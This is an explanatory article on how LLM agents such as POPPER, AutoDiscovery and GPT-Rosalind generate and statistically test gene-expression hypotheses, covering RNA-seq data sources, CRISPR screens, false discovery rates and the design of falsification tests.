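# Testing Gene-Expression Hypotheses with LLM Agents: Generation, Critique and Falsification

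## Gene-expression hypotheses and what it takes to test one

A gene-expression hypothesis is a claim about what makes a gene more or less active, or about what follows when its activity changes. One example is "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue." IL-2, or interleukin-2, is a signalling protein that makes T cells, a major class of immune cell, multiply. Biologists test such claims with laboratory experiments and public datasets. They have recently begun to delegate parts of this work to LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) plans steps, runs code or queries data, reads the output and decides what to do next. Some agents propose hypotheses, others design and run statistical tests of them, and a few systems handle the whole process, from proposing a hypothesis to judging whether the evidence supports it.

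*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the testing system POPPER, splits a hypothesis into variables, a relationship and a context. In the VAV1 example, the variables are VAV1 and IL-2 production, the relationship is "regulates", and the context is immune tissue. The relationship is the hardest part to test, because "regulates" is a causal word and most expression data show only that two things vary together.

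### From gene to number

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA. A neuron and a liver cell differ because they use different genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and for most well-studied genes it then builds a protein from the copy. This whole process is called gene expression, though researchers usually measure only the RNA. RNA and protein levels do not always rise and fall together, so RNA data alone cannot establish a claim about protein production.

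In RNA sequencing (RNA-seq), a laboratory extracts the RNA from a sample, converts it to DNA fragments and reads millions of them. Software matches each read to a gene and counts the reads for each gene. Raw counts are misleading because a long gene yields more reads than a short one at the same level of activity, and a more deeply sequenced sample yields more reads for every gene. Transcripts per million (TPM) corrects for both. The software divides each gene's read count by the gene's length, then rescales the results so that they total one million across all genes. A gene at 50 TPM therefore supplies about 50 of every million RNA copies in the sample. TPM measures a gene's share of the total, not its absolute output. If one very active gene doubles its output, the TPM of every other gene falls, even though the cells make as much of the other genes' RNA as before.

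Bulk RNA-seq measures average gene expression across the cells in a piece of tissue. Single-cell RNA-seq tags each cell's RNA with a barcode before sequencing, which gives a separate profile for each cell but much sparser counts. The choice matters whenever two samples contain different mixtures of cells. For example, inflamed gut contains more T cells than healthy gut, so bulk data will show higher expression of T-cell genes there even if no individual cell has changed its behaviour. This is differential expression, a difference in a gene's measured activity between two conditions or groups, but it is not evidence that inflammation switched those genes on.

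### Observation and intervention

RNA-seq measures gene expression and can be used in both observational and interventional studies. Observational studies compare groups that already differed before the study, such as sick and healthy people or liver and lung tissue. In an interventional study, an experimenter creates the difference between the groups.

The best-known observational resource is GTEx, the Genotype-Tissue Expression project. *The GTEx Consortium atlas of genetic regulatory effects across human tissues* (GTEx Consortium, 2020) analysed 15,201 bulk RNA-seq samples from 838 post-mortem donors, covering 49 tissues and cell lines. DNAnexus' *The Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) Dataset* reports 70 tissue annotations in the final release, version 11, so the groups an agent can compare may depend on which version it loads.

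Because GTEx also has each donor's genome, it can reveal expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are places in the DNA where people with different variants express a gene at different levels. The Consortium found a nearby eQTL for 94.7% of the protein-coding genes it detected, so finding one for a given gene is weak evidence for any particular hypothesis. A claim that gene A regulates gene B usually needs a distant effect, since the two genes tend to lie on different chromosomes, and the Consortium found effects between chromosomes for only 143 genes. eQTLs are observational, but they are stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because a person's inherited variants cannot result from the expression level. It remains uncertain which variant causes the difference, because people inherit neighbouring variants together, and one of the Consortium's statistical methods for separating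 them left a median of six candidates per eQTL. An association can also depend on context, such as sex. One variant was clearly associated with expression of the gene AURKA in men's skeletal muscle but had no association in women's.

Agents also draw on three other public collections:

- The Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO) is the general archive to which journals and funders send expression data. By 2023 it held more than 200,000 studies, observational and interventional alike. Each study has a Series record with a number beginning GSE, and the submitters write the description themselves, as NCBI's *GEO Overview* explains. An agent may have to work out from a stranger's wording which samples were the controls.
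- The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) covers more than 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples from 33 cancer types, by the count in NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*. It is observational.
- The GWAS Catalog collects genome-wide association studies, which look for DNA variants that are more common in people with a given trait. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* describes close to 7,000 publications on more than 15,000 traits, and the number of curated associations passed one million in 2025, as its team reported in *Changes to associations tsv download file* (2025). These too are observational, and most of them link a variant to a trait without measuring expression at all.

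Interventional data come mostly from CRISPR, in which a short guide RNA leads the protein Cas9 to a chosen gene. *High‐Content CRISPR Screening* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knockout, which cuts the gene and disables it permanently, from interference, which reversibly blocks its transcription, and activation, which increases its transcription. In a pooled CRISPR screen, researchers deliver thousands of guides to a population of cells, ideally one guide per cell. They then select cells by survival, or sort them by a fluorescent label on a protein, and sequence the guides to see which have become more or less common. *High-content CRISPR screening in tumor immunology* describes this procedure. The screen in *Central control of dynamic gene circuits governs T cell rest and activation* used 6,000 guides, most of them targeting about 1,350 genes that encode transcription factors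 and chromatin modifiers, to find what controls part of the IL-2 receptor in human T cells. Such screens provide direct evidence for claims that one gene regulates another. Huang and colleagues accordingly took their reference answers about IL-2 from a genome-wide CRISPR screen.

A sorted screen measures one chosen protein or trait. Perturb-seq disrupts many genes with CRISPR and measures the effect on the expression of thousands of others in single cells, by identifying each cell's guide RNA and RNA profile together. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) did this for 9,866 genes in a leukaemia cell line and for a smaller set in a retinal line, with more than 2.5 million cells in all. However, about 7.5% of the perturbations also silenced a neighbouring gene. The expression changes that a perturbation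 caused also had a median correlation of only 0.23 between the two lines, compared with 0.50 between two time points in the leukaemia line. A Perturb-seq result therefore supports a causal claim about the cells tested, but is much weaker evidence about other tissue.

### The statistics in one example

Suppose a technician silences gene A in four of eight dishes of T cells, chosen at random, and measures IL-2 RNA in all eight. The null hypothesis is that silencing gene A has no effect on IL-2 RNA, and the alternative is that silencing lowers it. Now suppose the four silenced dishes give the four lowest readings. If the null is true, the readings would have been the same whichever four dishes the technician chose. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose four dishes from eight, and only one gives the four lowest readings, so the probability of this result is 1/70, or about 0.014. This is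 the p-value, the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

The Type I error rate is the probability of accepting a claim when its null hypothesis is true. A researcher who accepts a claim whenever p is at most 0.05 has a Type I error rate of at most 5%. Huang and colleagues define the rate as the worst case over every data distribution that the null allows. Power is the probability of accepting a true claim. It means little on its own, since a program that accepted every claim would have a power of 100%.

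Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 genes as regulators of IL-2, 100 of them correctly, and each is tested with a Type I error rate of 5% and a power of 80%. On average, 80 of the true claims and 45 of the 900 false ones are accepted, so 36% of the 125 accepted claims are false. This is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all accepted claims, and it depends on how many of the proposals are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true, 86% of the claims accepted by the same tests would be false.

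The usual remedy is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It ranks the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no greater than 5% × k/1,000, and accepts the claims with the k smallest p-values. This threshold is hard to meet in a small experiment. With eight dishes, no p-value can fall below 1/70, so 286 of the 1,000 genes would have to reach that minimum before the procedure accepted any.

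Replogle and colleagues could check their false-positive rate using guides designed to target nothing. In the leukaemia line, 11 of 585 such controls (1.9%) appeared to change expression significantly, compared with 2,987 of 9,608 real perturbations (31.1%). At the control rate, chance would account for at most about 180 of the 2,987, or 6%. Analyses of stored observational data have no such controls unless someone constructs them, for instance by shuffling the columns of a table to remove any real associations.

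Agents can test the same claim repeatedly in different ways, which raises the risk of a false positive. If every null hypothesis is true, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. A pipeline therefore needs a rule for combining results. POPPER uses e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid when the number of tests is not fixed in advance.

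### Falsification

The name POPPER refers to Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that scientific theories can be refuted but never proved. If a theory implies an observation and the observation fails, the theory must be false. A successful observation does not prove the theory, because a rival may imply the same thing. A good test is therefore one that the theory would probably fail if it were wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued in 1906 that a theory implies an observation only when combined with assumptions about instruments, materials and conditions. A failed prediction therefore shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine broadened this argument in 1951. If silencing gene A leaves IL-2 unchanged, gene A may be irrelevant, but the guide RNA may also have failed, the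 T cells may have been at rest, or a second gene may have compensated. An experimenter can test some of these assumptions separately. Replogle and colleagues, for example, measured how far each target gene's own RNA had dropped and found a median drop of 85.5% in the leukaemia line.

The statistical tests in these pipelines can reject only the null hypothesis, "gene A does not regulate IL-2". Rejecting it counts in favour of the hypothesis that gene A does regulate IL-2, while failing to reject it leaves that hypothesis merely unvalidated in the scheme of Huang and colleagues. The null is therefore the claim at risk of refutation, whereas Popper recommended exposing bold theories to that risk. Duhem's difficulty also arises again. Suppose an agent finds that the expression levels of gene A and IL-2 are correlated across GTEx tissues, and rejects the null of no correlation. Both genes may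 simply be active in T cells, which are more numerous in some tissues. The test would then be correct to reject the statistical null, even though gene A does not regulate IL-2.

### LLM agents and the ReAct loop

Machines that form hypotheses and test them by experiment are older than language models. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that their robot scientist Adam had formed hypotheses about which yeast genes encode certain enzymes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for drugs against tropical diseases. Adam reasoned in formal logic over a model of yeast metabolism, whereas an LLM agent can start from a sentence in English.

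An LLM agent chooses the steps of an analysis and revises them as results come in. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) contrasts agents with copilots, which suggest code while a person directs the analysis, and with workflow engines, which run a fixed sequence of programs and can do so without error even when the analysis doesn't suit the question.

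Many agents do this with a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) start with an agent that chooses each action from a set A based on its context, the record of its past actions and observations. They enlarge that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from A, such as a search or a line of code, returns an observation. An action from L is a "thought", which has no external effect and returns no observation, but is added to the context and so influences the next choice. In data analysis, the loop becomes think, execute, observe. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the hypothesis that the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2. The agent notes that it needs GTEx tissue data and prints the first rows of the table to see which columns exist. Later, it compares GRAP2 levels in immune and other tissues using a Mann–Whitney U test,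 which compares the ranks of two groups.

The evidence for ReAct is mixed. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 transcripts of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, answering questions with the help of Wikipedia. When the model reasoned without looking anything up, invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of its failures; with ReAct, they explained none. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, rose from 16% of failures to 47%, and another 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains in a text game about household tasks came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and that swapping in synonyms was enough to disrupt performance. That criticism applies to ReAct's thoughts. The observations are harder to do without, because an agent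 that never sees an error message cannot repair its code. Developers have kept the pattern, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still presents it as a general paradigm. For expression data, the early figures suggest that an agent that reads real output is less likely to invent a number but can still choose the wrong test.

### The pipeline

A complete pipeline for testing hypotheses with agents has seven steps.

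1. Generate. A model reads papers, databases or expression data and writes a main hypothesis, the free-form claim under test.
2. Design a test. A design agent derives a sub-hypothesis, a measurable consequence with its own null and alternative, and names the data to use.
3. Criticise. A model looks for faults in the proposal, such as missing data or a repeat of an earlier test, and revises it; each such cycle is a critic round. A relevance checker, a separate model call, may then discard tests that bear only weakly on the main hypothesis.
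4. Run. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
5. Combine. A statistical rule merges this result with those of earlier tests.
6. Decide. The system accepts the main hypothesis, orders another test, or stops without accepting it when the budget runs out.
7. Take it to the laboratory. Researchers test the surviving claim in a new experiment.

Few systems cover the whole list. POPPER does not generate its own hypotheses, and Huang and colleagues ran it only on stored data. Pham and Hy, who mapped 109 agentic and related systems across biology, found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than external validation and new experiments. For the last step, they also distinguish between looking up a published experiment and running a new one. A published experiment that an agent looks up is part of the evidence behind its claim, however good the experiment was.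 Only an experiment that someone runs after the agent has committed to the claim can test it.

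## Generating hypotheses from papers and from expression data

LLM agents can generate hypotheses by connecting published findings that nobody has yet put together, or by looking for an explanation for the results of an expression experiment. Papers tend to yield plausible claims about well-studied genes. Expression data can reveal unexpected effects, including those of obscure genes, but the agent's explanation for them is often little more than a guess. Many systems combine the two methods by taking a result from the data and searching the literature for a mechanism.

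### Starting from papers

Generating hypotheses from published papers predates language models. By the mid-1980s, some researchers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others had found unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold. The two groups did not cite each other. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected their findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, and a small clinical trial later found some benefit. His reasoning had the form "A affects B, and B affects C, so A may affect C".

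An LLM agent can do the same with far more text. It turns a research goal into search queries, and retrieval software returns relevant passages, often by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of each query and passage. The passages go into the model's context, and the model writes candidate hypotheses that connect them. Some systems then search again to check whether anyone has already published the idea. Retrieval gives the model access to papers published after its training and gives readers sources to check. Google's AI co-scientist works largely this way, with further agents that criticise and rank the hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging* describes how the biologists Omar Abudayyeh and Jonathan Gootenberg used it. Their laboratory runs screens that switch thousands of genes on or off, and they asked the system to search the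 literature for factors that might reverse ageing.

Chains of this kind often fail in gene regulation. Gene A may activate gene B only in the liver while B activates C only in T cells, or A's effect on B may be too small to change C. Many papers also mention two genes together without establishing which regulates the other, so a model trained on them can correctly link the genes but get the direction of regulation wrong. Thomas Stoeger and colleagues showed in 2018 that biomedical research concentrates on a small minority of human genes, so an agent that reads only papers will find mostly material about those genes.

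Robin is another system that, like the co-scientist, has produced hypotheses that reached the laboratory. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the computational biologist Olivier Elemento pointed out that the validated hypotheses from both systems largely recombine facts already in the literature, such as known drug mechanisms. This is a minor limitation of generating hypotheses from papers, because a recombination can still be a new idea, as Swanson's was.

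### Starting from expression data

An agent that starts from data usually begins with a list of genes whose expression has changed. Suppose that disrupting gene A changes the expression of 200 other genes. The agent first checks whether the 200 include more members of a known pathway than expected by chance, a calculation called gene-set enrichment. If many of them work at synapses, the agent searches the literature for a connection between gene A and synapses, then writes a mechanism that would link the two. The enrichment comes from the data, but the mechanism comes from papers or the model's training, and several mechanisms usually fit the same list.

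The founders of PerturbAI, a San Francisco biotechnology company, demonstrated a small version in an April 2026 talk, which appears in OpenAI's *Decoding Biological Intelligence* (2026). They first gave ChatGPT a sample of 8,000 cells covering roughly 2,000 disrupted genes. It recognised a CRISPR experiment on brain cells and recommended analysing each cell type separately. The sample had only about four cells per gene, which is enough to describe the experiment in this way but far too few for a hypothesis about any one gene.

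They then presented a report on GRIN2B, which encodes part of the NMDA receptor, a channel through which neurons receive signals. One agent examined which cells responded and why, another examined the clinical evidence and risks, and a grader merged their work into one recommendation. The first agent found that the effects were concentrated in one set of neurons, where genes for synaptic communication had become less active. Biologists would have expected this from what they knew about GRIN2B, so the result is a useful check on the method rather than a discovery.

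Other agents choose their own questions. *CellVoyager* describes one that plans analyses of single-cell RNA data and runs them in a notebook, a document that combines code with its output. Its developers gave it only the background sections of 76 published studies and asked it to predict which analyses the researchers ran. It did up to 23% better than GPT-4o and o3-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. A high score on this test shows that an agent can predict the original researchers' choices, which is evidence of competence but hardly of novelty. The developers relied on three case studies to assess novelty, in which experts rated the agent's findings as creative and scientifically sound.

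In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), a population of agents explores data without a set question and reviews its members' findings. These findings included established biomarkers, extensions of known pathways and new proposals. Rediscovering established biomarkers shows that the agents can find real effects, but it is weaker evidence for the new proposals, which can't be checked against published results.

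### GPT-Rosalind and the mouse-brain atlas

In October 2026, OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research generated hypotheses from expression data on a much larger scale, running 1,946 agents on a Perturb-seq atlas of the mouse brain. Their preprint, *Distributed AI agents enable comprehensive discovery of biological insights at scale*, is dated 16 October, and OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* followed five days later. The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for life-science research that OpenAI makes available only to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

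The atlas dates from March 2026. Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, disrupted 1,947 disease-associated genes in living mice and profiled more than 7.7 million cells. The cells came from 74 animals (Orelli, 2026, *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*) and average about 4,000 per gene. PerturbAI's founders count hundreds of cell types in the atlas. If there were 200, each gene would have about 20 cells per type, and fewer in the rare types. Some of the changes an agent sees in such small groups will be due to chance, and there will be more of these as the number of comparisons grows.

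Each agent analysed one part of the atlas (Torres, 2026, *No. 032*). The figures of 1,946 agents and 1,947 genes count different things, so their near match does not mean that every gene had its own agent. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes agents separately analysing cell responses and searching the literature, then connecting the experimental results to existing knowledge. The system merged their output into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. Scientists can search the atlas, which the collaborators put on GitHub (Rockweew, 2026, *OpenAI usa milhares de agentes de IA para analisar cérebro de camundongos*).

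The run took 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that a person working through the genes and papers one at a time would need between several months and a year. They based this on an assumed reading time for each gene and paper and did not time anyone. Much of the speed came from running agents in parallel. If all 1,946 agents ran for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 hours of agent time, or 43 days for a single agent running continuously.

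Dividing the work among agents also widened the search. In the largest workload, the many-agent system cited more than 700 sources and a single agent cited 11. A likely reason is that a single agent has to fit all its reading into one limited context, while agents that share the work each have their own.

One of the leads concerns the gene Dctn1, which encodes part of dynactin, a protein complex that helps move cargo around the cell. Mutations in the human version cause Perry syndrome, a rare and fatal disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that disrupting the gene coincided with stronger activity among the genes for making cholesterol. GPT-Rosalind proposed cholesterol transport as a possible mechanism.

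The proposal makes biological sense. Cells sense cholesterol in one internal compartment, the endoplasmic reticulum, and switch on the genes for making it when too little arrives there. A failure of transport could therefore produce the observed change even in a cell with plenty of cholesterol. Niemann–Pick disease type C provides a precedent, since cholesterol gets stuck in another compartment and neurons die. But a cell that needs more cholesterol to repair its membranes, or one under general stress, might show the same increase. The atlas records RNA, which alone cannot show where the cholesterol is. The researchers say the idea needs experiments.

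### What the experts' preference measures

The main evidence for the quality of the reports is a blinded comparison in which experts read 20 matched pairs, each with one report from the many-agent system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), the experts preferred the many-agent report in 45 of 60 judgments and the single-agent report in 10, with five ties. The published figure of 75% is the 45 judgments out of 60.

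According to 凤凰网, the experts rated novelty, support from evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence. These are reasonable criteria for a report meant to suggest experiments, but they do not establish whether its explanation is true, because nobody had done the experiment that would settle the matter. An expert comparing two explanations of a result also picks one even if both are false.

Blinding hides the system's name but not how its reports look. A report that cites many more sources looks better supported, and an expert with limited time cannot check whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. The sample is also small. Experts who read the same pair will tend to agree, so 60 judgments on 20 pairs carry less information than judgments on 60 separate pairs would. If the experts agreed completely on every pair, the result would amount to about 15 pairs out of 20. With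 no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Measuring accuracy requires known answers. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* describes a benchmark that has them, built by LatchBio, which sells software for biological data. Agents receive raw data, much of it recording gene activity by position in a tissue, and must recover established biological conclusions without being told which method to use. The best agents scored 11.1% across 24 tasks. Explaining a finished atlas is a different task, so this score can't be used to estimate how many GPT-Rosalind leads are correct, and no comparable estimate exists.

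### Novelty and feasibility

Research in other fields gives some indication of how reliable expert ratings of LLM ideas are. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural-language-processing researchers to write research ideas and to rate ideas without knowing their origin. On a ten-point scale, ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

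In 2025 the same group randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying them out. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the model's lead disappeared. The models and the field differ from those in the mouse-brain study, but the same caution applies. Some faults in an idea become visible only when somebody tries to carry it out, and experts rated the mouse-brain reports before anyone had tried to carry out the ideas in them.

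Experts can also overrate an idea's novelty because they don't know the paper in which it first appeared. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the origins of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. An agent that searches the literature before proposing an idea should catch some of these cases, though a keyword search can miss the same method under another name.

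A system can easily generate new hypotheses if it ignores whether they are true. Pairing genes at random, for example, would produce thousands of regulatory claims that nobody has made. Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could propose relations among genes, chemicals and diseases that researchers published only after the models' training data ended. The models often proposed false ones. Checking the steps of a model's reasoning against sources helped identify the true hypotheses, which supports using retrieval even when the aim is a new idea.

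### Searching with a score

A system that can generate thousands of hypotheses needs a way to choose which to pursue. In mathematics, a program can often check a candidate with very little computation, so a search can try a great many. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Developers therefore choose among hypotheses using a score computed from existing data.

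*HypoGeneAgent* (2025) uses one such score, which rewards coherence, to decide how finely to cluster Perturb-seq results. An agent writes a hypothesis about what the genes in each cluster do, and the score is highest when the hypotheses agree within clusters and differ between them. On data from a leukaemia cell line, clusters chosen using the score matched known pathways better than those chosen using standard measures. A score validated against known pathways is good for annotation but may favour familiar hypotheses.

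AutoDiscovery, which Dhruv Agarwal, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and colleagues published in 2025, rewards the opposite. It looks for results that change the model's mind. Its score is Bayesian surprise, a measure that Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi had earlier used to predict where people look in a video. AutoDiscovery works on a stored dataset in a repeated cycle:

1. The model proposes a hypothesis H and an analysis that could check it.
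2. Before the analysis runs, the system asks the model many times whether H is true. The share of "true" answers gives its prior belief.
3. Agents write and run the code.
4. The system asks the same question again, now with the result E in the context. The answers give the posterior belief.
5. The system calculates how far the belief has moved and uses the answer to choose where to search next.

The belief takes the form of a probability distribution over θ, the chance that the model calls H true. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, from the prior to the posterior:

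S(H) = ∫ P(θ | E) ln [P(θ | E) / P(θ)] dθ

The surprise is zero if the result changes nothing and grows as the prior and posterior distributions separate. Suppose we start from a uniform distribution, and the model answers "true" in 2 of 10 trials before the analysis and in 9 of 10 afterwards. Adding the first set of answers gives a Beta(3, 9) prior with a mean of 0.25, and adding the second gives a Beta(12, 10) posterior with a mean of 0.55. The surprise is about 2.4. If the model had answered "true" 9 times before the analysis and 10 times afterwards, the surprise would be only 0.36.

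To choose the next hypothesis, AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each hypothesis is a point on a tree, and later hypotheses branch from it. In the standard form of the method, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

average reward + C √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to that branch, N is the number of visits to its parent and C is a constant. The average favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second term favours those that the program has rarely tried. A further rule, progressive widening, allows a hypothesis more branches as the visits to it accumulate.

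Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields, mainly with GPT-4o. With the same budget, it found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than competing search methods did. Human experts found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising, which is more informative because the search is designed to find results that surprise the model.

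A coding error, a mislabelled control group or a difference between laboratory batches can produce a result that nobody expected, so a search for surprising results will find these mistakes along with real discoveries. The posterior is only the model's estimate after reading the output, so asking the same model ten times does not supply ten independent pieces of evidence. If the model treats a faulty analysis as sound, it will report a large and confident change of belief. A result with a high surprise score is therefore worth checking again, starting with the code.

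### Making a claim testable

A generated idea is often too vague to test. A convenient way to make it specific is to use the form that Huang and colleagues use for POPPER, which consists of variables, a relationship and a context. The variables should be things that someone can measure or change. The relationship should have a direction and be stated as either causal or only a correlation. The context should give the species, the cell type and any condition that matters, such as whether T cells are at rest.

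A loose version of the Dctn1 lead might be "Dctn1 may contribute to neurodegeneration through altered cholesterol transport." Almost any finding about cholesterol would fit this sentence. A testable version of the claim that Dctn1 affects cholesterol transport could be "In excitatory neurons of the adult mouse cortex, knocking out Dctn1 within four weeks raises the share of the cell's cholesterol held in lysosomes, compared with neurons that received a non-targeting guide." Lysosomes release the cholesterol that cells take in, so a blockage in transport should leave more of it there.

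| Part | Loose claim | Testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Dctn1, "cholesterol transport", neurodegeneration | Dctn1 knocked out or intact; share of cholesterol in lysosomes |
| Relationship | "may contribute" | Knockout raises the share |
| Context | None given | Excitatory neurons, adult mouse cortex, within four weeks |

The rewritten claim would be false if the share stayed the same or fell. It leaves out neurodegeneration, which needs its own claim, for example that restoring cholesterol transport in these neurons reduces the number that die. With two separate claims, an experimenter could find that Dctn1 affects cholesterol transport but that the neurons die for some other reason.

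The context should be narrow enough that a supporter can't dismiss a negative result as coming from the wrong cells, but broad enough that the claim is of interest if true. The variables also need to be specific. PerturbAI's founders reported that disrupting GRIN2A had the opposite effect from disrupting GRIN2B. Both genes encode parts of the NMDA receptor, so a claim about losing "the NMDA receptor" could be true or false depending on which gene the experimenter disrupted.

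## Turning a hypothesis into a test that could refute it

Before anyone can run a statistical test on a claim such as "Gene GRAP2 regulates the production of IL-2," they have to choose a measurable consequence of the claim, find data on it and decide which results would count as evidence. POPPER, which Huang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses a language model for these steps.

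A POPPER user supplies a hypothesis and a maximum Type I error rate. The design agent, relevance checker and execution agent then produce one p-value at a time. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, combines it with the earlier e-values, and either accepts the hypothesis or starts another test. For gene hypotheses, Huang and colleagues allowed up to five tests. Finally, another model call, the summariser, writes a report for the user.

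A test could in principle be a new laboratory experiment, but Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, called this a "dream" in the talk *POPPER*. For gene hypotheses, the published version had 22 tables of stored data with about 85 million records, from sources such as GTEx, the GWAS Catalog and BioGRID, a database of interactions between genes and between proteins.

### The design agent

The design agent receives four things:

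- the main hypothesis
- the name of each table, its column names and an example row
- the tests it has already run, with their p-values
- earlier proposals that failed, either because the relevance checker rejected them or because the code did not work.

It returns a name for the new test, a description, a null sub-hypothesis and an alternative. Huang and colleagues published a full run on GRAP2 that used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The first proposal was as follows.

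| Part | First test in the GRAP2 run |
|---|---|
| Name | Tissue-wide expression correlation test |
| Description | Take the levels of GRAP2 and IL-2 RNA in each GTEx tissue and calculate the correlation across tissues |
| Null | The two levels are not correlated |
| Alternative | The two levels are correlated |

The execution agent shuffled the IL-2 values 999 times to see how often chance produced a correlation as strong as the real one, and obtained a p-value of 0.031.

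The design agent does not see the data, because a p-value is valid only if the choice of test did not depend on the results. An agent that looked at 20 unrelated tables and then proposed a test on the most promising one would usually find something "significant", even if every null were true. From the column names, the agent can learn which tests are possible but not which would succeed. The example row adds very little, since for GTEx it gives only the level of a smell-receptor gene in fat tissue.

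This protection is incomplete because the agent has access to earlier p-values. Jin's conditions for valid evidence include a ban on reusing data, but all four tests that counted in the GRAP2 run used the same GTEx table. Once earlier results showed that GRAP2 and IL-2 were correlated across tissues, a slightly different correlation test on the same tissues could be expected to succeed as well. The agent proposed one in the third round and got a p-value of 0.028.

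### The implication condition

POPPER's control of the Type I error rate depends on a logical link between each test and the main hypothesis. Let H₀ be the null of the main hypothesis, here that GRAP2 does not regulate IL-2, and let h₀,ᵢ be the null of the i-th sub-hypothesis. The implication condition is

H₀ ⇒ h₀,ᵢ for every i ≥ 1.

In other words, if GRAP2 does not regulate IL-2, the null of every test must be true. Every distribution of data that H₀ allows must therefore be one that h₀,ᵢ also allows. (Huang and colleagues state this containment the wrong way round in their explanation, but their proof uses the correct version.)

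Careful statistics cannot correct a test that breaks the condition. If GRAP2 and IL-2 are correlated for some reason other than regulation, the probability that a good test rejects the null of no correlation approaches 100% as the data grow. POPPER counts each rejection as evidence of regulation. If a run on a false claim has a probability ε of including at least one such test, the guaranteed limit on the error rate rises from α to α + ε. With α at 10% and ε at 20%, the limit would be 30%.

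The implication condition concerns what should follow if GRAP2 does *not* regulate IL-2. It is easy to confuse with its converse, which a scientist uses when predicting what should follow if GRAP2 does regulate IL-2. For example, if GRAP2 acts inside T cells to regulate IL-2, T cells must contain GRAP2 RNA. This prediction is correct, but finding the RNA is hardly evidence of regulation, because T cells contain RNA from thousands of genes that have nothing to do with IL-2. Huang and colleagues include the implication condition in the design agent's prompt, but they describe the agent as checking that the main hypothesis implies the sub-hypothesis, which is the converse.

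For a test to be fully informative, its prediction must follow from the hypothesis, or a failure would not count against the hypothesis. The prediction must also be false when the hypothesis is false, or a success would not count in its favour. Few analyses of stored data strictly meet the second requirement, because two genes might be associated for other reasons even if A does not regulate B. Huang and colleagues accept this and aim to meet the requirement approximately.

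In Jin's example, the main hypothesis is that LRRC32 is a drug target for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. The proposed implication is that if LRRC32 is not a drug target, its expression should not be high in the cell types involved in the disease. This may not hold, because LRRC32 encodes a protein found on regulatory T cells, which are present in the gut anyway. Its expression could be high in the relevant cells even if a drug against it did nothing for patients.

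### Rejecting a null and refuting a hypothesis

POPPER accumulates evidence against H₀, so it can accept the main hypothesis but never reject it. If the tests run out, the hypothesis remains unvalidated.

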